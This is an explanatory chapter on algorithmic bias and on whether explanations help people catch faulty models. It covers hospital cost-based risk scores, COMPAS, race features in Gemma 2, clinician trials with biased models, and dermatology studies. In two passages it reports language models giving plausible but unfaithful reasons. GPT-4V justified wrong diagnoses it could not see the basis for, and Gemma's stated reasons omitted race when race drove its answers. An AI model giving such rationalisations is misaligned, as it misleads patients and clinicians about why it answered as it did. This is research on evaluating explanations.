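The planted tags and blurs made models use the wrong inputs. A model can also forecast the wrong outcome from sensible inputs, and an accurate account of those inputs may look reasonable. In the best-known medical case, American hospitals used such a model to choose patients for extra care, and many Black patients were not selected although they were sicker than White patients who were.

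### Forecasting cost instead of illness

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so many systems use commercial software to decide who should get them. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used model in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. Its inputs came from a year of insurance claims and included diagnoses, medication and costs, but not race.

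The team had scores, diagnoses, test results and costs for 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital's programme automatically selected patients for enrolment if their scores were above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether the patients would benefit.

The main test needed no explanation of the model. For a fair score, this equation should hold when $Y$ is a measure of illness:

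$$E[Y \mid \text{score}, \text{Black}] = E[Y \mid \text{score}, \text{White}]$$

Black and White patients with the same score should be equally ill on average, but Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse anaemia than White patients with the same score, so differences in how doctors recorded diagnoses don't fully explain the gap.

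When $Y$ was the cost of care, the two sides were roughly equal. At the median score, care in the following year cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. The manufacturer had trained the model to forecast cost, and the model did so about equally well for both groups. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including trouble getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and differences in how doctors treat Black patients.

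To estimate the effect of this bias, the researchers simulated a correction, replacing healthier White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Better software probably couldn't close the whole gap that figure measures, because the simulation used illnesses that a model would have had to forecast. The team also trained new models on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% of patients when a model forecast total cost, and 26.7% when a model forecast the number of active chronic illnesses.

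The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. A new version, which forecast a combination of health and cost, reduced the excess to 7,758.

### A faithful explanation of an unfair ranking

An invented example shows why feature attributions could have missed this fault. A model forecasts next year's cost as $1,000, plus half of last year's cost, plus $1,000 for each chronic illness. Two equally ill patients each have four chronic illnesses. Last year, the White patient's care cost $10,000, while the Black patient's cost $8,000 because appointments were harder to get. SHAP compares both with an average patient who has one chronic illness and whose care cost $4,000.

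| | White patient | Black patient |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for the average patient | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Credit to past spending | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| Credit to chronic illnesses | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Credit to race | none | none |
| Forecast | $10,000 | $9,000 |

If the programme takes everyone above $9,500, only the White patient gets a place.

The model is additive, so these shares are exactly what it computes. Race has no share because it isn't an input, and changing the race in the patient's record would not change the forecast. The forecasts may be right about next year's costs. They are unfair because the link between spending and illness differs by race, which the table doesn't show.

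A careful developer might still wonder why a model of medical need relies so heavily on past spending. That would be a useful clue, but checking what the model forecasts would provide the same one.

Adding race as an input might not have revealed the problem either. In Obermeyer and colleagues' data, Black and White patients with equal scores later had about the same medical costs. Race would therefore have added little to a forecast of cost, and SHAP would probably have assigned it little importance.

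Doctors did little to correct the ranking, even though the hospital showed them information from patients' records and insurance claims. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those forecast to have the most illnesses would have given 26.9%.

*The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) explains why removing race from the inputs often fails to remove bias. Other inputs can act as proxies, carrying some of the same information or the effects of past discrimination. One example is a parole model that uses the number of previous offences, which may partly reflect biased policing.

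### Two ways of counting errors in COMPAS

COMPAS is a score from 1 to 10 that forecasts whether a defendant will reoffend. Courts in many parts of the United States use it, but its maker, Northpointe (now equivant), keeps the formula secret. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, where judges mainly used them to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compares the scores of 7,214 defendants with their criminal records over the next two years. It counts scores of 5 or more as higher-risk.

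| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rated higher-risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low-risk, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher-risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its charge of bias on the first two rows. In its *Response to ProPublica*, the company, equivant, argued that the scores are equally accurate for both groups, which the third row supports. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016), in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, also concluded that ProPublica had failed to show racial bias.

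All three rows can be correct at once, because simple arithmetic connects them:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

FPR, FNR and PPV are the percentages in the first, second and third rows, and $p$ is the share of the group who reoffended. In ProPublica's data, $p$ was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants, so the first fraction is 1.06 and 0.65 respectively. Even if the second and third rows were identical for both groups, Black defendants who didn't reoffend would still be about 1.6 times as likely as their White counterparts to get a higher-risk rating. These rates are approximate, because *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reported a mistake in how ProPublica assembled its two-year data.

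Obermeyer and colleagues could settle a similar dispute because they had measures of illness separate from cost. ProPublica counted people as reoffending if police arrested them again, and had no measure of crime separate from those arrests. If police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, the records overstate how often Black defendants reoffend, and comparing scores with those records can't reveal that error.

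### A simple model fitted to a secret one

ProPublica also wanted to know whether race affected the scores themselves. Nobody outside the company could inspect the formula, so ProPublica built a post hoc explanation by fitting a logistic regression to the ratings of 6,172 defendants. The inputs included race, sex, age group, number of previous offences and whether the person later reoffended. In this regression, being Black multiplied the odds of a higher-risk rating by 1.6. ProPublica reported this as Black defendants being 45% more likely to get such a rating.

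Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, object that a model fitted to COMPAS scores can depend on race even if COMPAS doesn't. ProPublica had sorted defendants into three age groups: under 25, 25 to 45 and over 45. Rudin and colleagues plotted the scores against age and traced the lower edge, where people with no criminal record tended to be. The edge curved downward, most steeply among the young. In their 2018 preprint, they estimated that the raw score for violent crime fell by about 0.2 points a year up to age 22, but by only 0.025 a year after 48.

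Suppose a score depends only on age and gives 8 points to a 19-year-old and 5 to a 24-year-old. Among defendants under 25, three-quarters of the Black defendants are 19 and the rest are 24, while a quarter of the White defendants are 19 and the rest are 24. The average score is 7.25 for Black defendants and 5.75 for White defendants. A regression that treats everyone under 25 as the same age will show the 1.5-point difference as an effect of race, although the score doesn't use race.

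Black defendants in Broward County tended to be younger, so something similar could have happened there. Rudin and colleagues subtracted their estimate of the age effect from COMPAS's general reoffending score and tried to predict the remainder. Their most accurate method had a typical error of 0.521 points without race and 0.506 with it. Because including race improved the prediction so little, they infer that COMPAS depends on race only weakly, if at all, after allowing for age and criminal history.

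This is a strong objection to ProPublica's regression, but it doesn't show that COMPAS is unbiased. Rudin and colleagues had none of the questionnaire answers about work, education or drug use, and they acknowledge that only the company could verify their reconstruction. They also worry that the score may rely on answers linked to poverty, such as how hard it is for the defendant to find a job that pays more than the minimum wage. If previous arrests partly reflect biased policing, a score can be unfair even when race has no effect on it after allowing for criminal history.

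The company's own account of the model was no more reliable. Its documentation contained an equation that multiplied age by a fixed weight, which would produce a straight line instead of the curve. Rudin and colleagues' reply to company staff, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, disputes that readers should have taken this equation as an informal description. Outsiders have also been unsure how many inputs the score uses. Researchers counted 137, but equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* states that most of those questionnaire items are not used in the risk score. People who publish explanations can also hide bias by choosing what to leave out.

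Secrecy also makes individual mistakes harder to correct. Rudin and colleagues describe Glenn Rodríguez, who was refused parole after someone entered wrong information into his COMPAS assessment. He found the error but couldn't prove that it had affected his score. Anyone with access to the formula could have checked by correcting the entry and recalculating the score.

### Looking for race inside a language model

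A language model reading clinical notes can use almost any word as a proxy for race. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) searched two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model for internal features linked to race. Only 4.3% of the hospital discharge summaries they used mentioned the patient's race.

They used a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features, the same type of tool used to search for shortcuts in chest X-rays. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the passages that activate it most. The existing labels, based on general text, were often wrong for medicine. For example, one feature labelled as vehicle repairs responded to heart valve replacements.

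Ahsan and Wallace then trained a simple classifier to predict from the features whether a patient was Black or White. By itself, the most predictive feature achieved an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger. In both models, this feature responded to phrases such as "African American" and to conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. More worryingly, it also responded to mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and prison.

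A feature might respond to these words without affecting the model's answers, so the researchers artificially increased the feature's activity while the model read summaries of 500 hospital stays and judged whether each patient might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Increasing a feature for White patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger.

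These numbers show that the model associates Black patients with belligerence, but they overstate the effect of this association in ordinary use. The researchers chose a strength for the change that produced many "yes" answers while keeping the text fluent. A real patient's notes might activate the feature far less.

The model also had to give reasons for each answer. None of these mentioned race, even though the researchers had changed only the feature for race. In one example, the model cited the patient's stress and anxiety instead. A doctor reading that reason would have had no cause to suspect that race was involved. The internal search revealed the role of race, which the written explanation omitted.

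### Removing the feature

Ahsan and Wallace had more success finding the feature than using it to reduce bias. In a simple test, they asked the models to invent patients with a given condition and counted how many were Black. They compared switching off the feature with adding an instruction to avoid stereotypes.

| Condition | No change | Instruction added | Feature switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
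| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

They then tried more realistic tasks, in which a model read about a patient and judged the risk of one of these conditions, or decided whether to give pain relief. Each case came in two versions that differed only in the patient's stated race. Comparing the model's answers to the two versions, without looking inside the model, revealed a statistically significant difference in all five tests. The largest was for fibroids, where describing the patient as Black raised the log odds of a "yes" by 0.51. That increase would turn an estimated chance of 50% for a White patient into about 62% for an otherwise identical Black patient.

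Switching off all the features related to race, seven in one model and nine in the other, reduced the gap by only 0.05 for fibroids and 0.03 for high blood pressure in pregnancy, and had no effect in the other three tests. Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race worked better, significantly reducing the gap in four of the five tests. For cocaine abuse, the instruction overcorrected, making the model more likely to flag White patients.

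One likely reason for the failure is that information about race is spread throughout the model. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) had earlier tried to change the race of invented patients by copying internal numbers from one run of a model into another. This worked better when they changed several neighbouring layers together. Gender was easier to change because the model held that information in a small group of middle layers, according to the summary of their results in *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* (2026).

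In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) reached a similar conclusion with three other models. They looked for neurons, the small units inside a network, whose output pointed toward words for a racial group. Some of the text they used came from real clinical notes, which might state a patient's race or only hint at it, for instance by mentioning a Spanish interpreter. Reversing and strengthening the neurons' activity changed some biased predictions, but much of the bias remained.

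Their results also show that a feature's label can mislead. When the team looked for signs of White patients in notes that mentioned only language or country, they mostly found words like "Russia" and "Moscow". Switching off a feature found this way might do little for White patients who weren't Russian.

Features that carry information about race may also carry medical facts. Ahsan and Wallace point out that removing all of these features could remove clinical knowledge the model needs. Keeping some of them requires deciding, for each one, whether a medical concept is acting as a proxy for race. Both studies used small models from 2024 or earlier, so larger and newer models may represent race differently.

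A bias inside a model doesn't always change its answers. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 17 language models, some with several settings, on cases that included the pain-relief cases from Ahsan and Wallace's study. They changed only the patient's race and sex, which they either stated or suggested with a name. They used names in case the models were more careful when a prompt mentioned race openly. They also measured how often a model changed its answer to an identical prompt.

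None of their 1,386 comparisons across the full set of models showed a reliable difference after correction for the number of tests. The models' ratings of pain were nearly the same for every group. The evidence on opioids was weaker because a smaller study of four models in the same paper couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. Ahsan and Wallace had found differences on some of the same cases, but they measured how strongly a model leaned toward "yes" or "no", which can shift without changing the answer.

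Responses varied far more between models than between patients. The share of responses that gave the same White male patients the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93%, depending on the model and its settings.

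## Whether clinicians notice a biased model when shown its explanations

Amann and colleagues expect doctors to disregard a forecast when an explanation shows that the model relied on something irrelevant. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this with deliberately biased models in a randomized trial of 457 hospital clinicians, published in JAMA in December 2023.

### Three models with a built-in bias

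The participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. In a web survey, they read about patients with acute respiratory failure, whose lungs could no longer keep their blood gases at safe levels. The cause might be pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease often caused by smoking. The distinction matters because antibiotics treat bacterial pneumonia but not heart failure.

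For each of nine cases, clinicians saw the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray, and judged whether each of the three diseases was present. According to The Hospitalist, the first two cases, which measured the clinicians' own accuracy, came without AI; the next six came with a model's scores; and the last came with advice from an imaginary colleague.

In the six AI cases, a model scored each disease from 0 to 100. Three cases used a standard model and three used a biased one, and the clinicians didn't know which was which. The team randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see only the scores. The other 226 also saw a Grad-CAM heat map on the X-ray whenever a score was above 50.

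The trial's registry entry, the University of Michigan's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, describes three biased models. One gave a high score for heart failure to every patient with a body mass index of 30 or more. Another gave a high score for pneumonia to every patient aged 80 or over. The third gave a high score for COPD whenever the team had applied a certain filter to the X-ray. Each clinician saw only one of these biases, with standard scores for the other two diseases.

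The team produced the pneumonia bias by training a network to estimate age and presenting it as a pneumonia model, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The network's heat map highlighted bones, whose density changes with age, instead of the lungs. Michael Sjoding, a senior author of the trial, told Axios that the map for heart failure marked body fat (*AI guardrails can fall short in health care*, 2023).

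### What the numbers allow one to conclude

Accuracy here is the share of judgments about the three diseases that matched the reference diagnosis. The 95% confidence intervals give the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well.

| AI input | Accuracy | Change from baseline, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 73.0% | | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
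| Standard model with heat maps | 77.4% | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat maps | 63.9% | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The biased scores clearly made clinicians less accurate. Each clinician made nine judgments with the biased model, so the 11.3 percentage point fall in accuracy is about one extra mistake per person. Only three of the nine judgments concerned the disease for which the model was biased. If all the extra mistakes were about that disease, accuracy on it fell by about 34 points.

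The heat maps recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the lost accuracy, with an interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. They could therefore have recovered more than half of the loss, but they didn't make the biased model safe. Even at the favourable end of the interval, clinicians who saw its heat maps were 4.9 points less accurate than with no AI.

The apparent benefit of heat maps with the standard model is just as uncertain. They added 1.5 points, but the two intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be chance.

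The baseline cases always came first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the changes from baseline. The comparison between clinicians with and without heat maps doesn't have this problem, because the team assigned clinicians to the two groups at random.

### Why an odd heat map was not enough

Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had considered the faults obvious, because the maps highlighted only areas unrelated to the disease. The team had expected clinicians to notice the faults and stop relying on the scores.

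To catch a biased model from its explanation, a clinician has to know that the bright area raised the score, recognise that this area is irrelevant, conclude that the score is unreliable and go back to their own judgment. Jabbour suspects the problem is at the first step, since "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating". People can also fail at a later step, like the testers in Adebayo and colleagues' dog-breed experiment who noticed the odd maps but still recommended the model.

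Ignoring a strange heat map is sometimes reasonable. Saporta and colleagues' Grad-CAM maps often missed a device that the network had correctly detected. A clinician who has seen this happen has some reason to treat a highlighted collarbone as a quirk of the method.

Accuracy fell mainly because the clinicians accepted the model's false alarms, which lowered their specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom they correctly judged not to have it. The biased models could make only this kind of mistake, because they always scored too high. Jenna Wiens, another senior author, gives the example of a model that underestimates heart failure in women because it was underestimated in its training data. If such a model had wrongly scored a woman below 50, the trial's software would have shown no heat map, so her doctor would have had no explanation to check.

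A web survey also differs from a ward, where clinicians can examine the patient and order another test but may have less time. The participants were fairly young (median age 34), and radiologists might understand heat maps better than they did. Everyone saw the same kind of explanation, for at most six cases in one sitting, so they had little chance to learn what a sound model's heat maps usually look like. The team registered the trial nine months after it ended, so readers can't use the registry to confirm that the team chose the outcomes in advance.

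Testers could have found all three biases without a heat map. Counting false alarms separately for heavier and older patients would have exposed two of them before any clinician saw the models, though a tester who didn't think to check the X-ray filter might have missed the third. Jabbour recommends this kind of validation before hospitals use a model. American regulators have asked developers to let clinicians review a model's reasoning. Axios quotes Sjoding calling this "a nice premise" that won't necessarily fix a systematic problem.

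### Estimating the age of a fetus

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) tested a more detailed explanation than a heat map. They adapted the kind of network that Rudin recommends for images, which compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. From an ultrasound scan of a fetal head, the network estimated the fetus's age to within a range of about two weeks. It could also show the comparisons behind the estimate, and four of them accounted for 80% of its reasoning on average.

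Nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician in Britain judged 65 scans in each of three rounds, at least a day apart. They worked alone in the first round, saw the model's estimates in the second, and also saw its comparisons in the third. Sonographers normally measure the head and look up its size on a growth chart, but here they had to judge by eye, which they are not trained to do.

The ten participants' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimates, and to 14.3 with the explanations. The second drop wasn't statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the participants' individual changes, runs from about 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so the group would have done better by copying its estimates every time.

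The team measured reliance by how far each participant moved from their first estimate toward the model's:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{first estimate} - \text{final estimate}}{\text{first estimate} - \text{model's estimate}}$$

A sonographer who first estimates a gestational age of 20 weeks, sees a model estimate of 24 and settles on 23 has moved three quarters of the way toward the model's estimate, a weight of 0.75. The average weight was 0.65 without explanations and 0.71 with them, but the difference was not significant.

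Nicolson and colleagues also checked whether participants were right to rely on the model. They counted a decision as appropriate if the participant moved toward the model's estimate when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, or didn't move toward it when it was further away. The share of appropriate decisions rose from 66% to 69%, which again was not a significant change.

These averages conceal large differences between people. Six participants improved when they saw the explanations and four did worse, as these examples show:

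| Change in average error | The participant's view of the explanations |
|---|---|
| 7.1 days better | They showed which area the model used and increased trust |
| 7.1 days better | They suggested where to look, but were sometimes completely wrong |
| 2.8 days better | Some involved fetuses of a very different age, for no clear reason |
| 0.4 days worse | Proof that the model is accurate would be explanation enough |
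| 4.4 days worse | They removed any interest in the model's estimates |
| 4.6 days worse | It was interesting to see how the model reached its answer |

The first person in the table went from agreeing with the model on 49% of scans to agreeing on 98%. The person who lost interest went from 97% to 69%, and became less accurate by agreeing less often with a model that was usually better than they were.

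Participants who said afterwards that the explanations had helped them tended to improve. In an earlier prescribing experiment, by contrast, such ratings didn't match how much the explanations influenced participants. Nothing the team recorded beforehand, such as age, experience or opinions of AI, predicted who would benefit, but with ten people the study could have detected only a very strong predictor.

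Average confidence rose from 3.33 to 3.39 on a five-point scale when participants saw the explanations. If explanations create false understanding, as Babic and colleagues worry, confidence should rise without a clear gain in accuracy. But this rise is tiny, and it may have come from doing the task for a third time. Participants who found the explanations helpful gave more low and more high ratings, which suggests they were using the explanations to judge individual scans. Trust in the model didn't rise, and participants ended the study less comfortable with using such software in their own practice than they began it.

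The study used a fairly accurate model with no deliberately planted fault, so it shows how differently clinicians respond to explanations of such a model, but it can't show whether they would notice a biased one.

### How typical these results are

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations. About two-thirds of the studies had ten or fewer participants, and the reviewers rated only eight as having a low risk of bias. The review includes neither Jabbour's trial nor Nicolson's study. Jabbour's trial is a notable omission because its 457 clinicians are more than half as many as the 861 participants in all 51 studies combined.

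Most of the reviewed studies reported good results, except when they tested safety, for example by including wrong predictions to see whether clinicians would follow them:

| What the studies measured | Studies | Positive results |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the explanation | 33 | 25 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 |

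The figure for diagnostic decisions is too high, because some studies compared clinicians who had both a prediction and an explanation with clinicians who had no AI. *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation* (Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, 2024), which the reviewers count as a success, tested 35 Canadian neurosurgeons. They looked at 25 brain scans and decided whether each tumour was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade of glioma, or a lower grade. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. Almost all of the improvement came from the prediction, and the further gain from the heat map wasn't statistically significant.

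A heat map that misrepresented the model is unlikely to be the reason for this, because the team had compared 16 methods and chosen the one that best matched what the model computed.

The surgeons made 89 decisions on scans that the model got wrong. Working alone, they were right in 50 of them. That number fell to 42 after they saw the model's prediction and was 43 after they saw the heat map, so the heat map made up for only one of the eight correct decisions lost.

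The surgeons also rated, from 0 to 10, how closely each map matched their own clinical judgment. In two of the team's published examples, the map for a correct prediction scored 3.1 and the map for a wrong one scored 4.1, so a surgeon who judged the predictions by how plausible their maps looked would have trusted the wrong one more.

Like the sonographers, the surgeons differed a good deal. Jin and colleagues asked the surgeons before each explanation whether they wanted to see it. Twenty-three of the 35 said yes for fewer than 30% of the scans, while seven said yes for more than 70%. They asked for explanations more often when the model disagreed with them.

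Only four of the reviewed studies were done in real or near-real patient care, and their results conflict. In one, 45 emergency doctors saw predictions and Grad-CAM maps while reading X-rays for COVID-19, and didn't change their diagnoses. In another, clinicians at three centres became significantly better at grading narrowed neck arteries. Jabbour's results are therefore less favourable than the average study's, but similar to those of the more careful studies.

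### Whether other explanations or training would help

Ud Din and colleagues conclude that examples and familiar medical concepts are more promising explanations than heat maps. In a study of 16 clinicians, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% when the software showed similar past cases. In another, ten clinicians were more accurate when they saw the evidence for and against a diagnosis than when they saw a single prediction. Both designs probably help because they make people compare alternatives instead of glancing at a heat map.

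But these studies are small. The largest study in favour of examples had 118 participants, but they weren't medical experts, and its main results were about understanding, trust and satisfaction. Nicolson's comparisons with training scans, also a form of example, brought no clear improvement. A study of six clinicians found that explanations using examples and concepts raised confidence in both right and wrong predictions. With written reasons from a language model, clinicians wouldn't have to interpret a picture, but those reasons can be unfaithful too.

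More detailed explanations don't necessarily help. When researchers gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of a breast cancer model, the clinicians' diagnoses became less accurate. Expertise in reading images may not be enough either. In an experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions about mammograms, heat maps didn't reduce overreliance on wrong suggestions, with or without added numerical details. The researchers designed these explanations by hand, so the experiment tested how radiologists respond to heat maps, not whether the maps accurately reflected a model's reasoning.

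There is less evidence about training. Nicolson's participants received written instructions and demonstration videos, but several still found the explanations confusing. None had used heat maps to analyse images before, and a video cannot replace months of practice. None of the 51 reviewed studies followed clinicians over time to see whether they learned when to rely on a model.

Another approach is to have the software withhold doubtful predictions, so that clinicians don't have to spot them. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that this partly reduced the harm that inaccurate predictions did to treatment decisions. But clinicians also missed more conditions and left more of them untreated than when they worked without AI, possibly because they took a missing prediction to mean that the disease was absent. Withholding predictions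 had a bad effect only on clinicians who were new to AI. This gives some support to training, although experienced users may differ in other ways. The method also requires software that can identify its doubtful predictions, and a model that has learned to link obesity with heart failure may give its highest confidence scores to the patients it gets wrong.

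## Written explanations from language models in skin diagnosis

Patients who ask a chatbot about a mark on their skin get written reasons rather than the heat maps that clinicians saw in Jabbour's trial. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested written reasons on both the public and doctors. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. The preprint's two main figures were a gain of about 13% when the AI was right and a loss of about 21% when it was wrong. Columbia DBMI, the lead author's department, repeats both figures in its summary, *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

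### One model for the diagnosis, another for the reasons

In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training decided whether photographs showed melanoma or an ordinary mole (nevus). Each person judged 12 photographs from a pool divided evenly between melanomas and moles, and between light and dark skin. The AI was right about 10 of the 12.

In the second, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students typed up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs. Most of the photographs showed eczema, Lyme disease, a rash called pityriasis rosea or a rare cancer called cutaneous T-cell lymphoma.

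The team randomly assigned people to four kinds of assistance. One group saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. Each of the other groups saw a prediction with either a Grad-CAM heat map, three similar photographs or a few written reasons.

The team trained image models to make the diagnoses and used GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that can read images, to write the reasons. They gave GPT-4V the photograph and the diagnosis, right or wrong, and asked it to explain the diagnosis in short bullet points. GPT-4V had no information about how the image model had reached its answer, so it could only look for features that fitted the label. Its reasons could therefore be plausible without reflecting how the image model had made the diagnosis.

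In one case, the image model misclassified an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma. GPT-4V's explanation supported this diagnosis with the sentence "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Xu and colleagues found that the explanations rarely described signs that were absent, but often cited signs that were only partly present or hard to see. Someone who checked the explanation against the photograph would find roughly what it described, and could easily take this as confirmation of the diagnosis.

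The lay participants had also just studied a standard checklist for melanoma, which includes asymmetry, irregular borders and mixed colours. The team told GPT-4V to follow the same checklist. Its reasons may therefore have been more convincing to them than to someone who had never seen the list.

### Larger gains and larger losses for lay people

With the AI's help, lay people's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. Almost all of the improvement was in recognising harmless moles. Accuracy on melanomas rose by only half a percentage point, which could easily be chance.

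The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with each kind of assistance.

| Assistance | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written reasons increased both the gain in accuracy when the AI was right and the loss when it was wrong, which suggests that people simply followed the AI more often. Reasons that helped people judge the AI's answers would have increased the gain but reduced the loss.

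The evidence for this is statistically modest. Compared with the prediction alone, neither the larger gain from right advice nor the larger loss from wrong advice was significant by itself. But the gap in accuracy between right and wrong advice was significantly wider with written reasons (34.5 points) than with the prediction alone (23.2 points). The 95% confidence interval for the extra 11.3 points runs from 1.0 to 21.6.

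Written reasons had the best overall result because the AI was right five times out of six. If $a$ is the share of photographs that the AI gets right, the expected changes in accuracy are:

$$\text{written reasons: } 13.4a - 21.1(1-a) \qquad \text{prediction only: } 8.6a - 14.6(1-a)$$

Written reasons lead to higher average accuracy whenever $a$ is above about 58%, provided people respond to a less accurate AI in the same way. Almost any model worth using would exceed that threshold. But average accuracy counts a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally bad, even though a patient who wrongly decides that a melanoma is harmless may delay seeing a doctor.

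Lay people were also poor at telling good explanations from bad ones. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, written explanations still raised accuracy about 9 points more than poorly matched photographs and at least 11 points more than poor heat maps. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing. When the AI was wrong, written explanations also weakened the match between people's confidence and their accuracy.

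### Whether expertise protected the physicians

Physicians' first diagnoses were correct more often when they saw the prediction alone, by 25.8 percentage points. The gain was 21.6 points with heat maps, 21.0 with similar photographs and 17.7 with written reasons. These differences could be due to chance, but there is no sign that any explanation improved accuracy more than the prediction alone did.

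When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy changed by at most about 2 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that medical knowledge acts as a "cognitive firewall", because physicians can check an explanation against what they already know.

The accuracy figures are weak evidence for this. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time, so they had little accuracy to lose. A physician who replaced a wrong diagnosis with a different wrong one from the AI would score the same. The lay people started at 69.7% and chose between two answers, while the physicians filled in their answers with the help of a list of 445 conditions.

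Comparing the physicians with the medical students avoids the difference in tasks. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they were correct only on photographs that the AI also got right. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians. It was 7.3 percentage points lower among people who knew more about skin disease.

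But this measure mixes up relying on the AI with not knowing the answer. Suppose a physician ignores the AI completely and has an 11.5% chance of being right about each photograph. The chance that they miss both of two photographs that the AI got wrong is:

$$(1 - 0.115)^2 \approx 0.78$$

More than three-quarters of such physicians would be labeled deferential even though they never followed the AI. If physicians know more than students, fewer of them will get the label even when both groups rely on the AI equally. The same problem affects the finding that deferential participants were less accurate before they saw the AI's answer, because people who know less are more likely to get the label whatever they do with the advice.

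Columbia DBMI goes further, saying that physicians' resilience "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience", but the preprint shows no steady trend. Participants with 10 to 20 years of experience were less often deferential than those with one to three years, but those with more than 20 years did not differ significantly from the one-to-three-year group.

A better test would count how often people replaced their own diagnosis with the AI's wrong one. The team could do this for the participants who recorded a diagnosis before they saw the AI's.

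Written reasons did appear to help physicians judge when they were right. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with written reasons, compared with 0.08 without AI. Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians were wary of the text and therefore thought harder. A doctor who knows when they are unsure can refer the patient to a specialist, so this benefit could matter even without a gain in accuracy.

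### Seeing the AI's answer first

The team also varied when participants saw the AI's answer. Some first judged each photograph without the AI, then saw its answer and could change their own. Others saw the AI's answer from the start, then reconsidered after the software had hidden it. The order made no significant difference to final accuracy among either lay people or physicians.

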